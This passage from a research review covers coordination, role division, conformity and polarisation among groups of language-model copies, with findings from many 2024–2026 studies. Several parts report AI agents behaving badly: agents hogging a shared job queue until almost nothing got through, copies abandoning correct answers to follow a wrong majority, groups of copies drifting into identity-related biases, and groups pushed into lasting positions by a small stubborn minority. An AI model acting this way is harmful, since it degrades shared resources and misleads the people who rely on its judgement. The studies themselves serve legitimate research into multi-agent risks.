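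Patil and colleagues built this into a network. At every step, each agent draws a random number and broadcasts it, and the numbers set the agents' ranking. Each agent ignores teammates ranked below it and takes account of those above, so the top agent considers only the task and the others adapt to the agents above them. In the two-agent game, agents trained with six standard methods scored 0% when each took its most probable action and 50% when they sampled their actions. The ranked team scored 100% either way. With three agents and three actions, agents trained with the standard methods scored at most 22%, the same as random guessing, and the ranked team again scored 100%.

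Replacing the ranking with noise from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, lowered the score to that of the standard methods. An older method in which the agents act in a fixed order also scored 100%, but someone has to supply the order. With the ranking, a network trained with two agents on the three-action game scored 0% when a third agent joined, which is worse than guessing, and training failed altogether with five agents and five actions.

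Identical agents can sometimes take different roles without random numbers if their surroundings differ. In a foraging task where food reappeared at random places, Patil and colleagues' agents did about equally well without the ranking, because each already had a different view of the food. Such differences may no longer be enough when the setting changes. On a simplified version of the computer game StarCraft, the team without ranks won every battle of the type it had trained on but none of a larger type. The ranked team won 83% of the battles of the first type and 50% of the larger ones.

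In *The Symmetry Trap*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues study agents that learn by gradient steps, which are small adjustments to a policy in the direction that raises reward. They prove that if two such agents start out identical in an anti-coordination game, the agents stay identical and end up choosing at random. They also derive a threshold below which differences in the agents' design are too small to move them out of this state. Kianercy and Galstyan's equations have no such threshold. Below the critical temperature, a smaller gap between the agents still grows, but takes longer.

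*Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests how removing identifiers affects learning on grids of 8 × 8 to 32 × 32 cells. All agents use one network and have to reach a single goal, and each agent's input normally includes a tag with its number. With the tags, teams on small, uncrowded grids learned to succeed together, teams on crowded grids nearly always failed, and teams in between repeatedly gained and lost coordination. Without the tags, success hardly varied with crowding, and stable coordination never appeared. Updates to the network were also often several times larger, apparently because agents with the same policy all push it in the same direction, so small disturbances add up instead of cancelling.

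This is better evidence that identifiers affect learning than that they create roles, because every agent was heading for the same goal and the experiment measured joint success and stability, not who did what. The paper is also inconsistent about how noisy the updates were without tags. Its discussion describes their variance as low and flat, while its appendix describes a steep rise.

### When separate roles pay

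Whether teammates should take different roles depends on how much a second agent adds by doing the same thing as the first. *From Geometry to Strategy*, a paper by Li, Liu and colleagues in *Physical Review E*, studies this with simulated particles that learn to catch targets in circular, elliptical and square arenas. Loughborough University describes the paper in *New Publication on cooperative and competitive behaviors in multiagent reinforcement learning systems* (2026). Cooperating agents often came to occupy different regions of the arena, while competing agents tended to overlap.

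This is probably because a cooperating agent that follows its partner adds few catches to the team's total, whereas a competing agent that leaves the richest region loses it to its rival. Competing agents can still separate, as the players that Lovett and Fu analysed did when each one's reach was narrow enough. In the arenas, the result also depended on the arena's shape, the number of agents and the location of the targets. Random noise in the rewards made separation easier by moving the agents out of symmetric arrangements that worked only moderately well.

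In simulated football, teams benefit when players take different roles, but too much difference hurts them. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained teams while controlling how far the players' policies could differ. Players with one shared policy usually all chased the ball. When the researchers required moderate differences, pairs of players learned to pass, and in teams of five one player became a goalkeeper, although all five had the same body and reward. Over 10,000 matches between the best team of each kind, the diverse team won 50.6%.

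However, five players who could kick the ball failed to learn the game when nothing limited how much they could differ. Bettini and colleagues attribute this to the players becoming too different to share what they learned, so that each had to learn to dribble from scratch. In the two-player version without kicking, results were worse when the amount of difference was half or two and a half times the best level. Each training condition had only three runs, so the exact best level is uncertain.

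Divergence can also help agents that belong to different owners. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two firms hiring from the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each firm's AI agent can study either CVs or application letters, which are equally informative. If both agents study the same documents, they make the same mistakes, and 69% of each firm's recruits are highly productive, compared with 73% if they study different ones.

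It is harmful for copies to choose differently when a task needs several agents in the same place at the same time, or when all agents must follow the same standard. In these cases, any method that makes copies diverge regardless of the task will break up teams that should have stayed together.

### Why language-model copies find it hard to differ

Language models sample their words, so they seem to have the private randomness that the theory requires, but they use it poorly. Ballestero and colleagues asked people and 16 language models open questions, such as naming a city. When the goal was to answer differently from another player, two copies of one model still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for two people.

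The models often reasoned correctly that they should choose an obscure city, but a copy following the same reasoning may choose the same one. Copies clashed less often when the researchers told them to write a long list of valid answers and then pick one at random. Pairing different models or giving the copies different personas also reduced clashes. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy had little effect. Raising the sampling temperature reduced clashes too, but it made copies worse at tasks where they had to give the same answer.

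A role label alone may not make identical copies act differently. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, had two copies of a model collect eight balls in at most ten steps, without talking. If both reached for the same ball, neither got it. At temperature zero, pairs never finished, whether their prompts were identical or labelled one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower". Both copies went for the most obvious ball, collided, changed their choices in the same way and collided again. The task itself was easy, since two players choosing uniformly at random would have needed fewer than six steps on average.

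Asking each copy to predict its partner's move helped only partly. The predictions were over 90% accurate when both had to choose the same ball, which they could already do without predicting, but only about 30% accurate when they had to choose different ones. A copy that imagines its partner mostly reproduces its own reasoning, so when both try to avoid the other's choice, they end up choosing the same ball.

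To solve this, Yuan, Fang and colleagues propose that each copy work out a division of labour for the whole team and take the part that belongs to its label. The Leader might start from the left and the Follower from the right. As with the serial numbers in the ring, the label becomes useful once a common rule gives it a meaning. The copies' similarity helps here, because they tend to arrive at the same plan. Each copy first decides whether a target needs one agent or all of them, so the method also keeps the team together when a target needs everyone. Across three kinds of scene, success rose from 71.1% with partner prediction to 99.6% with this method.

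Similar clashes appear in less artificial work. Besides the 18 of 30 agents that picked the same branch name, Anthropic describes a group of agents told to work together while each created something impressive. Over half built either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

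Duplicate names and projects waste effort, but copies that compete for a limited resource can bring a system to a halt. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested access 30 times a second, a tactic that could have worked if few agents had used it. In one run, the system accepted only 117 jobs from 2.4 million requests.

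The joint defection in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma is a different problem, because separate roles would not have solved it. With the payoffs given earlier, one cooperator and one defector earn 5 between them, while two cooperators earn 6, so both copies should have cooperated.

### Roles that form during the work

Copies given the same prompt can still specialise when they work for long enough and can see what the others have done. Anthropic gave 45 agents an identical prompt to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they all shared a forum. The agents built their own tools and came to focus on particular types of flaw. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned its own part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens.

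Specialisation probably explains only part of that difference. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the core directories to which the independent agents were restricted, and within those directories the two methods cost about the same per flaw. They did find different flaws, though, with only 12 in common. The task also suited a group, because an agent that missed a flaw did not spoil the others' work.

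Pal, Wang and Buehler (2026) observed role formation on a larger scale in SwarmWorld, a simulated world where hundreds of initially identical language-model agents build machines and structures. According to the encyclopedia entry *SwarmWorld* (Envisioning, 2026), the agents became explorers, builders, caretakers and coordinators without anyone assigning these roles, and they changed roles as the society's technology matured. Each agent saw only its own surroundings, so the copies' contexts differed once they were in different places. Most reuse of technology began when an agent found an existing object, not when another agent told it about one.

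The researchers removed the agents and then tested the objects against disturbances that the agents had not seen. The societies had produced a broader and more resilient range of technology than agents searching alone, but solitary search remained competitive for the single best object. Division of labour therefore helped mainly when the goal was variety.

Envisioning's *emergent role differentiation* suggests three conditions for such roles: an environment that records past actions, a task that rewards specialists, and enough agents and time for early differences to reinforce themselves. The first two fit Anthropic's search for flaws, where a forum recorded what others had tried and a repeated discovery was worth nothing. They are less useful for explaining why some models divide up a task while others in the same setting do not.

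Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 copies of a model 12 hours to build a fantasy game in a shared body of code, and the results differed between models. Copies of two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files, and their changes often conflicted. In groups of 80, they proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively, but few made it into the game. Copies of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent mostly kept to its own files. Only copies of Sonnet 5 worked on shared files and still had a high rate of accepted changes.

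Agents that keep to separate files avoid collisions, but their pieces may still not form a good whole. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and speeds too fast or too slow for a human player. Prompts that prescribed types of team, or appointed one agent chief executive, made little difference. The Leader and Follower labels also failed, but building a game was a much harder job, and bad design may have mattered more here than poor division of labour.

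Roles that agents invent for themselves can also be inefficient. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), identical agents with different pieces of information set up their own hubs and relays to pass it on. These groups used about as many tokens as 21 independent agents, and twice as many as a hub that the researchers had designed, because members used tokens while waiting for the hub and negotiating transfers.

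Agents may need much less discussion if they first exchange the right information. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) had copies of one model share their rankings of the available goals once and then decide independently who should take which. Most of their decisions were compatible on the first attempt. When two copies disagreed, each decided independently once more, and a random draw settled any remaining disagreement.

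## How a group of copies settles on one choice, and why group size matters

Similarity helps copies that only need to agree, though it hampers those that need to take different roles, and it doesn't determine which option they agree on. If two options are equally good, roughly half of a large group will start on each by chance. The group can still reach agreement without a leader or a vote if each agent tends to adopt the option most others have chosen. A lead of a few agents then makes the next agent more likely to join the leading side, which increases the lead.

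### The majority force

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) measured this tendency in ten language models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. All the agents in a group ran on the same model. The two options were named only "k" and "z", and half the agents started on each. At each step, the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents with their current options, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agent had no memory of earlier steps and could not see its own current choice. The researchers offered no reward and did not ask the agents to agree. They used letters because the models strongly preferred "yes" to "no", and they swapped the two letters at random to cancel any remaining preference.

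Let m be the lead of the first option, meaning the share of agents that support it minus the share that support the second. It is 0 for an even split and 1 when everyone supports the first option. The probability that an agent chooses the first option was close to

P(m) = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × m)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β is the majority force. At β = 0 the agent tosses a coin, and at very high β it always joins the majority. The formula fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which leaned slightly against small majorities. Physicists use the same rule, known as Glauber dynamics, for the Curie-Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the average direction of all the others.

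Suppose 55 of 100 agents support the first option, so that m is 0.10. With β = 2, the next agent chooses that option with a probability of 60%. This is more than the 55% who already support it, so on average the lead grows. At 60 supporters the probability is 69%, and at 69 supporters it is 82%. The lead stops growing at about 98 supporters, when as many agents leave the majority by chance as return to it. With β = 0.5, the probability at 55 supporters is only 52.5%, so the lead shrinks and the group stays divided.

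The threshold is β = 1. This is the same as the critical temperature in the Q-learning model, because a majority force of β has the same effect as a temperature of 1/(2β) in the earlier coordination game. The agents here don't learn or remember, however, so their current choices are the only record of the group's past.

### Where full agreement breaks down

A stable majority is easier to reach than unanimity. With β = 2, an agent that sees everyone else on one option still picks the other about 2% of the time. A group of 50 therefore has about one dissenter at any moment, and soon has none by chance. A group of 1,000 has about 20, and almost never has none. De Marzo and colleagues show that quick, full agreement requires β to be above roughly half the natural logarithm of the number of agents, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. The time to reach full agreement grows logarithmically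 with group size above that threshold and exponentially below it.

In most of the models, β fell as the group grew. The β needed for a group to settle on one choice rises with group size, and the critical group size is where the two values are equal.

| Model | Estimated critical group size |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku | below 20 |
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
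| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000, the largest group in the experiment |

Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs with 50 agents, but the researchers did not test it in larger groups because of its cost. The figures for large groups are based mainly on measurements of β. For GPT-4 Turbo, the researchers ran only three full simulations with 500 agents and one with 1,000.

Weaker models failed to follow the majority even though they could count. When the researchers asked for the more frequent letter in a nearly balanced list of 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75%. But when the letters stood for other agents' opinions, GPT-4 Turbo followed the majority closely and GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly did.

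The critical size rose steeply with a model's scores on standard benchmarks, and the paper compares it with the limit of about 200 sometimes proposed for informal human groups. Öz (*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, 2026) urges caution about this comparison, because people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, while these agents saw only a list of choices.

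De Marzo and colleagues also simulated what could happen to a group above its critical size. They started with 150 copies of Llama 3 70B and gave each about ten chances to change its choice. If a group still disagreed, they split it by opinion. The population divided step by step into smaller groups that stayed together, including one of 25 that agreed quickly. Because the researchers imposed the splitting rule, the simulation shows which group sizes are stable, but not whether agents would separate on their own.

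### When the copies share a preference

Few real choices are as neutral as "k" and "z". In a follow-up study, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine newer models on 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political. They added one term to the formula:

P(m) = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × (m + h))]

The bias h works like extra votes for the option the model prefers. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent in an evenly split group chooses the preferred option 69% of the time, and the group moves to that option. But if more than about 72% of the agents start on the other option, the majority outweighs the bias, and the group settles with about 94% of its members on that other option. At β = 2, this can happen only if h is below about 0.27. With a stronger bias, the group moves to the preferred option from any starting point.

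Groups of 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". From an even split, they always moved to gender self-identification. When 70% of the copies started on biological sex classification, some runs ended on each option, and when 90% did, nearly all runs stayed there. When the options were "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the groups always moved to renewable energy. The researchers estimate that a group can get stuck against its own preference on over 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

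The paper calls this state collective misalignment. The term covers any outcome opposite to the one the group would choose from an even start, even on questions where people disagree. The mechanism would work the same way for an unsafe option, but only if the model's bias against it were weak enough.

Temporary pressure can lock a group into a choice. When the researchers added 35 agents that always supported "biological sex classification" to a group of 50 and later removed them, the group stayed on that option. On the energy topic, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. For some pairs of options, fewer than one stubborn agent for every ten ordinary ones was enough. Each agent responds to the opinions it sees, so a small minority that posts more often than the others could have the influence of a much larger one.

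The follow-up study also complicates the earlier result on group size. In the three models that the researchers tested with 20 to 500 agents, β stayed level or rose slightly as the group grew, while the bias tended to shrink. Both the models and the options differed from those in the first study, and the researchers did not isolate the cause of the different results. The critical sizes in the table were measured on particular older models under one prompt, so they may not apply to groups of copies in general.

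### Conventions that form in pairs

Agents can rarely see what everyone else has chosen. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) studied agents that met only in random pairs. Each agent in a pair chose a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they differed. Each agent's prompt included its last five encounters but did not mention a larger population, and agents received no reward for agreement across the whole group.

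Groups of 24 copies settled on a single name with each of the four models (three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). All but the oldest model's groups did so within 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 also agreed, as did groups that chose from 26 letters.

Groups settled on some names much more often than others, even when agents had shown no preference at first. When the only names available were Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8% of the time in their first encounter, which is within the range of chance for 10,000 trials. They chose it 48.7% of the time in the second encounter and 56.3% in the third. Their preference for M grew as they met more partners who used it.

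The bias came from how the model responded to mixed experiences. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, then Q against a partner's M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, an unbiased agent would have chosen Q just as often, but this one did so only 45% of the time. Ashery and colleagues conclude that groups can have biases that tests of isolated agents miss. That is true when the agents are tested with an empty memory, as is usual, but a tester who gave one agent every possible history could find the asymmetry without running a group.

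The researchers then measured how hard it was to overturn a convention. They started with groups that had long agreed on one name and added agents that always used the other. The share needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2% with Llama 3 70B (a single agent in a group of 48) to 67% with Llama 2 70B. It took more agents to displace the name that the model tended to favour. Copies of Llama 3.1 70B abandoned the weaker name without any outside pressure. The threshold in comparable experiments with people was about 25%. The range among these models is too wide for any single figure to apply to all of them.

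### Larger groups make a shared bias decisive

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used the same game to study what changes as a group grows. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B on 11 pairs of words, many of them with social meaning. An agent that remembers five encounters and chooses between two words has only 1,365 possible memory states, so the researchers could record each model's probabilities of choosing each word in every state once. After checking that smaller simulations matched groups of live models, they used these probabilities to simulate groups of thousands.

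Interaction changed the models' preferences in three ways. It could amplify a preference that individual agents already had, create one where they had none, or reverse the original preference. Copies of GPT-4o, for example, were neutral between "White" and "African" at first, but their groups favoured "African" more and more as they grew:

| Agents in the group | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
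| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | about 100% |

Larger groups are more predictable because random choices average out. If 100 agents each pick one of two words at random, one word will typically lead by about 10 percentage points. Among 10,000 agents, the typical lead is 1 point. Chance can easily outweigh a shared bias of 3 points in the smaller group but almost never does in the larger one. A larger group has the same effect as a low learning rate had for the pair of Q-learners.

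Group size also determines which kind of small difference matters. The outcome in a small group often depends on differences between agents, such as who met whom first, while in a large group it depends on differences between runs, such as a different model or word pair. When the choice was between "her" and "his", the four models had nearly identical individual preferences, but groups of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 settled on "his".

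The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama 3.1 choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ-32B choosing between "Black" and "White". Adding agents can also reverse a bias. An individual copy of Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay", so a test with three or four agents would have missed the reversal. Small groups tend to settle on whichever word leads in the first few meetings, which reflects the agents' initial preference. Larger groups stay mixed for longer, so the model's response to a mixed history matters more.

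These results conflict less than they seem to with De Marzo and colleagues' first study, in which large groups failed to agree. Flint and colleagues tested which word wins when a group agrees, while De Marzo and colleagues tested whether it agrees at all, after removing the bias that would have pushed it to one side. In Flint and colleagues' study, an agent that has met the same word in five successive encounters has no sign that anyone still uses the other, whereas De Marzo and colleagues' agents had the full list and could see every dissenter. Even in Flint and colleagues' simulations, large groups of Llama 3.1 agents did not always settle. When the words were "less" and "more", agreement on either word was unstable, and the group remained mixed.

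### Predicting a group from its first opinions

In the models described so far, all agents and all relationships are alike. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) varied both. They ran 9,600 groups of 32 agents, each group on one of four small models, through eight rounds of discussion about mathematics problems or political statements. The agents in a group shared weights but had different contexts. For political statements, each had its own personal profile, and for mathematics, each had seen the solution to a different problem. The researchers told every agent which of its contacts were friendly and which were unfriendly.

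They described each group with the Ising model, a more general relative of the Curie-Weiss model. Every possible arrangement of opinions has an energy:

E = −½ Σ J_ij s_i s_j − Σ g_i s_i

Here s_i is agent i's opinion, +1 or −1. J_ij is +1 if agents i and j are friendly, −1 if they are unfriendly and 0 if they have no contact. The number g_i is the agent's own leaning on the question. Energy is low when friends agree, opponents disagree and agents hold the opinions they lean towards. Opinions tend to move towards lower energy, with some randomness, so that the log-odds of agent i choosing +1 are

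β × Σ J_ij s_j + g_i

A single β for all relationships sometimes predicted opinions little better than chance, so the researchers fitted separate strengths for friendly contacts, unfriendly contacts and contact of any kind. On a score where guessing gets 50%, the improved model scored 75–86% when predicting agents' next opinions on questions not used to fit it. When predicting all eight rounds from only the initial opinions, it scored 61–77%, compared with 53–65% for assuming that no agent changes its opinion. For a group of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it scored 80–82% for the next round and 67–70% from the initial opinions.

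The initial opinions therefore help predict where a group will end up, but they don't determine it. El and colleagues ran every group four times with the same agents, question and network, so that only random sampling differed. The runs often ended differently, for instance with a clear majority in one and a split in another. The fitted model was better at predicting how common each type of outcome would be, with an average error of about 3 percentage points for mathematics and 5 for politics.

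All the fitted groups were below their critical temperature, which is consistent with weak opinions growing stronger as the discussions went on. Friendly contacts influenced an agent much more than unfriendly ones, and in most cases even an unfriendly contact's opinion slightly attracted the agent, which favours consensus over lasting division.

### How far the results apply outside these experiments

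De Marzo partly accepts the objection that choosing between two letters reveals little about agents that do real work. In an interview with Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, he describes majority-following as an ingredient of coordination that reveals nothing about dividing up labour or understanding others' intentions. He expects goals and rewards to make agreement easier, but his experiments included neither.

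The objection is weaker against majority-following itself, because models also follow the majority when the options mean something and when one of them is wrong. Dolan describes another study by De Marzo's group, in which models compared the lengths of lines and did similar visual tasks. The models were always right when they answered alone, but they began to choose the wrong answer when the prompt said that other participants had chosen it.

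A group can still abandon its majority view when a different answer is correct. On El and colleagues' mathematics problems, groups with all four models switched from incorrect to correct answers more often than the reverse, and correct agents influenced their friendly contacts more than incorrect ones did. Political statements have no correct answer to settle on, and with three of the four models, opinions drifted toward the political right during discussion. An early lead therefore has less influence on a group that can check its answers than on one choosing a naming style or a file format.

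Flint and colleagues tested a version of their game in which agents gave short reasons for their choices. Groups of initially neutral agents still developed biases, and the biases still grew with group size. The researchers have not yet established whether reversals also occur in this version.

The details depend heavily on the wording of the prompt and much less on sampling temperature. In De Marzo and colleagues' first study, two of five wordings of the same request changed Llama 3 70B's behaviour so much that the formula no longer fitted well. In the follow-up study, the curve stayed S-shaped under all five wordings, but β and h shifted. For an opinion pair near the boundary, rewording the introduction could therefore determine whether a group can get stuck on the option it would normally reject. The curves barely changed when temperature varied between 0.2 and 1.0 in the first study,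 or between 0.1 and 0.5 in the second.

Researchers have studied the effect of network structure less. De Marzo's agents saw everyone, and in the naming games any two agents could meet. El and colleagues' fitted model carried over to types of network it had not been trained on, though its accuracy in predicting from initial opinions ranged from 60% to 89% depending on the type. They also found that opinions on the same question could consistently develop differently on a different network. Who listens to whom can therefore change the outcome even when the agents and their initial opinions stay the same.

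## How trust and labels split a population into opposing camps

El and colleagues decided in advance which agents in their discussions were friendly to each other. Agents may also decide for themselves whom to trust, based on whether they agree with the speaker. Trust and opinion can then reinforce each other until the population divides. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) model this loop in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* and then add a meaningless group label.

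### One exchange between two agents

Each agent in the model has an opinion on several yes-or-no issues. Each issue is a list of 30 numbers, much like a language model's internal representation of a question. To form an opinion, an agent multiplies each number by the agent's own weight for it and adds up the results. A positive total means yes. Each agent also keeps a distrust score for every other agent. At each step, a random speaker states its opinion on a random issue to a random receiver, and only the receiver learns from it.

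Two probabilities describe the receiver's view before it updates. The first, a, is the probability that the statement is right, judged by the receiver's own opinion. The second, d, is the probability that the speaker has things backwards. At d = 0.5 the speaker's word is worthless, and above 0.5 it is evidence for the opposite. Together they give the evidence, Z, which is how likely the receiver thought it was to hear this statement:

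Z = a × (1 − d) + (1 − a) × d

If the receiver is 90% sure of its opinion and 90% sure of the speaker, Z is 0.82 when they agree and 0.18 when they disagree. The receiver then adjusts both beliefs in the direction that would have made the statement less surprising. Two factors set the size and direction of the changes:

opinion factor = (1 − 2d) × g(x) / Z

distrust factor = (1 − 2a) × g(y) / Z

Here x and y are the scores behind a and d. A score of 0 corresponds to 50%, 1 to 84% and −1 to 16%. The function g is the height of the bell curve, which is greatest at 0, so firm beliefs tend to move less. The model multiplies each factor by a term that shrinks as the receiver grows more certain.

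The sign of each bracketed factor determines the direction of change. If d is above 0.5, the opinion factor is negative and the receiver moves away from what the speaker said. If a is above 0.5, the two agree, so the distrust factor is negative and trust grows.

Suppose a receiver is 60% sure that the answer is yes and has no view of the speaker, so d is 0.5. The speaker says no, which sets a to 0.4 and Z to 0.5. The opinion factor is zero because the receiver has no reason to believe or disbelieve the speaker. The distrust factor is 0.2 × 0.40 / 0.5 = 0.16, which raises d to 0.53. When the speaker says no again, the receiver takes this as slight evidence for yes. The table continues the exchange, using the model's equations, its starting uncertainties and an issue vector of length 1.

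| Times the speaker has said no | Receiver's confidence in yes | Probability that the speaker has it backwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 53% |
| 2 | 61% | 56% |
| 5 | 69% | 67% |
| 10 | 86% | 85% |

A second speaker that said yes ten times would have the same effect on the receiver's opinion, but the distrust score d would fall to 15%. The friend's yes and the opponent's no both push the receiver towards yes. The receiver applies the same distrust score to a speaker on every issue, so it will now tend to learn the opposite of what this opponent says about everything else.

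If the receiver had begun with 80% trust in the speaker, a single "no" would have moved its opinion to almost exactly 50% but lowered its trust only to 78%. When a trusted speaker disagrees, the receiver's opinion and its trust both shift, and whichever it holds less firmly shifts more. Whether two agents end up as allies or opponents can therefore depend on who spoke first and on which issue.

### Camps without any group bias

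Caticha and colleagues simulated eight populations of 400 agents that discussed five issues. All agents followed the same rule, but each began with random opinions and levels of distrust. At first, most pairs were neither similar nor opposed. After each agent had heard every other about 500 times, nearly every pair was either aligned and trusting or opposed and distrustful, and each population had split into two camps.

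A third camp would be hard to sustain, probably because the issues have only two sides. An agent that distrusts two opposing camps learns contradictory things from them, and as soon as it leans towards one, it begins to trust that camp because they agree. The division lasts because agents update less as they become more certain.

These starting differences were not tiny. Copies that began with clear, nearly identical opinions and no distrust would mostly agree, trust each other more and stay together. The model therefore explains how scattered opinions form two hostile blocs better than how a uniform population splits.

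A perceptual bias shared by many agents can prevent the split. In further simulations with 40 agents, Caticha and colleagues made some agents perceive every message as more agreeable than it was. When enough agents had this bias, trust spread and the population reached consensus. Making agents perceive messages as less agreeable than they were produced widespread distrust.

### Adding an arbitrary label

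Caticha and colleagues next gave each agent a label, A or B, unrelated to the issues. A fraction f_b of the agents were biased. A biased agent added the bias strength b to its agreement score x when the speaker shared its label, and subtracted b when the speaker had the other label.

Bias has the most influence while opinions are still weak. With b = 0.5, a receiver that is 60% sure of yes would treat a no from its own group as mild agreement and trust the speaker more. It would treat a yes from the other group as mild disagreement. If it were 90% sure of yes, the same bias would only weaken the effect of agreeing with an outsider.

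Labels vary between agents, while b and f_b describe the whole population and vary between runs. The researchers simulated populations of 100 agents at 90,000 combinations of b and f_b, running each combination twice, and found four collective states.

| Bias in the population | Who trusts whom | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Common, in favour of the other label (b below 0) | Agents tend to distrust their own label and trust the other | No consistent camps |
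| Weak or rare | Two camps, unrelated to the label | The same two camps |
| Common, in favour of the own label | Trust follows the label | The two labels hold opposed opinions |
| In favour of the own label, but with many unbiased agents | Trust follows the label | Divided, but not along the label |

The first state never settles into camps because its constraints conflict, which physicists call frustration. If three agents with the same label all distrust each other, each should hold the opposite opinion to the other two, but on a yes-or-no issue at least two of the three must agree.

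In the last state, biased agents trust by label, while unbiased agents preserve a division of opinion unrelated to label. This state persists rather than gradually becoming the third state. When Caticha and colleagues let the discussion run 2,000 times longer in populations of 40 with b = 1 and half the agents biased, the average match between label and opinion moved only from 0.033 to 0.034, where 1 is a perfect match. With b = 0.5 and every agent biased, the average match was about 0.6.

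A test of a single agent could measure b but not how common the bias is. The number of issues also matters. When 40 agents discussed 100 issues instead of five, the same four states appeared, but opinions followed the label over a much larger part of the range. With only five issues, much of each agent's set of weights is never used, which limits how far opinions can align.

### Does a language model update in this way?

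Caticha and colleagues tested the two factors separately on gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. To test opinions, they asked it to answer questions about a fictional archive, such as which of two canal locks had opened first. The model saw six records, an analyst's past score out of 20 and the analyst's conclusion. The researchers then added contrary records until the model changed its answer, and compared how many records this took with and without the analyst's conclusion. The model's opinion moved in the predicted direction in 94.7% of 550 such measurements.

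To test trust, the researchers gave the model an opinion on a mild topic, such as whether education needs to be difficult, and showed it another agent's earlier statements. They asked how likely that agent's judgement was to be sound, added a new statement and asked again. Of 712 changes in trust, 86.0% went in the predicted direction. The sizes of the changes also matched the theory fairly well, with correlations of 0.90 for opinion and 0.85 for trust, after the researchers fitted one overall scale for each experiment.

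These results support both halves of the loop, but the opinion test made it easy for the model to learn to believe the opposite of what the analyst said. If an analyst has been wrong on 16 of 20 yes-or-no questions, it is sensible to bet against the next answer. The test doesn't show whether a model would do the same with a speaker it distrusts only because they have disagreed before. It also used only one model at one level of reasoning effort, and every population in the study consisted of the simple simulated agents. Caticha and colleagues name tests in populations of language-model agents as the first step for future work.

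El and colleagues' experiments give a reason to doubt that such populations would split as readily. Agents rarely moved away from an unfriendly contact's view. The clearest case was GPT-4o-mini on political statements, where this effect was only about a sixth as strong as the tendency to move towards a friendly contact's view. Strong personal leanings could still keep two camps apart. The agents also knew only that a contact was unfriendly, which is a weaker reason to believe the opposite of what it says than a record of wrong answers.

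### Copies that drifted together

A more direct test also found no spontaneous division. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had groups of ten copies of one model discuss subsidies for electric cars. Each agent had a one-sentence persona and answered the same six survey questions after every round. Its answers placed it on a scale from −1 (against) to +1 (in favour), and the researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of these positions.

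When all the agents started at 0 with neutral personas, their views stayed close together in every population, with a spread of about 0.03 after 30 rounds. Letting agents choose whom to listen to made no difference. Populations that began with differing views did not polarise either, even when agents listened only to the most convincing peer or were biased towards arguments they already agreed with.

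The model mattered more when the agents began with varied views (a spread of 0.47). The table shows the spread after 20 rounds for four of the six models.

| Model | All agents heard everyone | Agents chose whom to hear | Agents had group identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| claude-opus-5 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

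Copies of gpt-4.1 tended to choose like-minded peers, which preserved two existing clusters. The clusters moved further apart than they had started only when the agents had group identities. This condition was much stronger than simply labeling agents A or B, because the labels matched the agents' initial views, the prompts spelled out each group's position, and agents gave their own group more weight.

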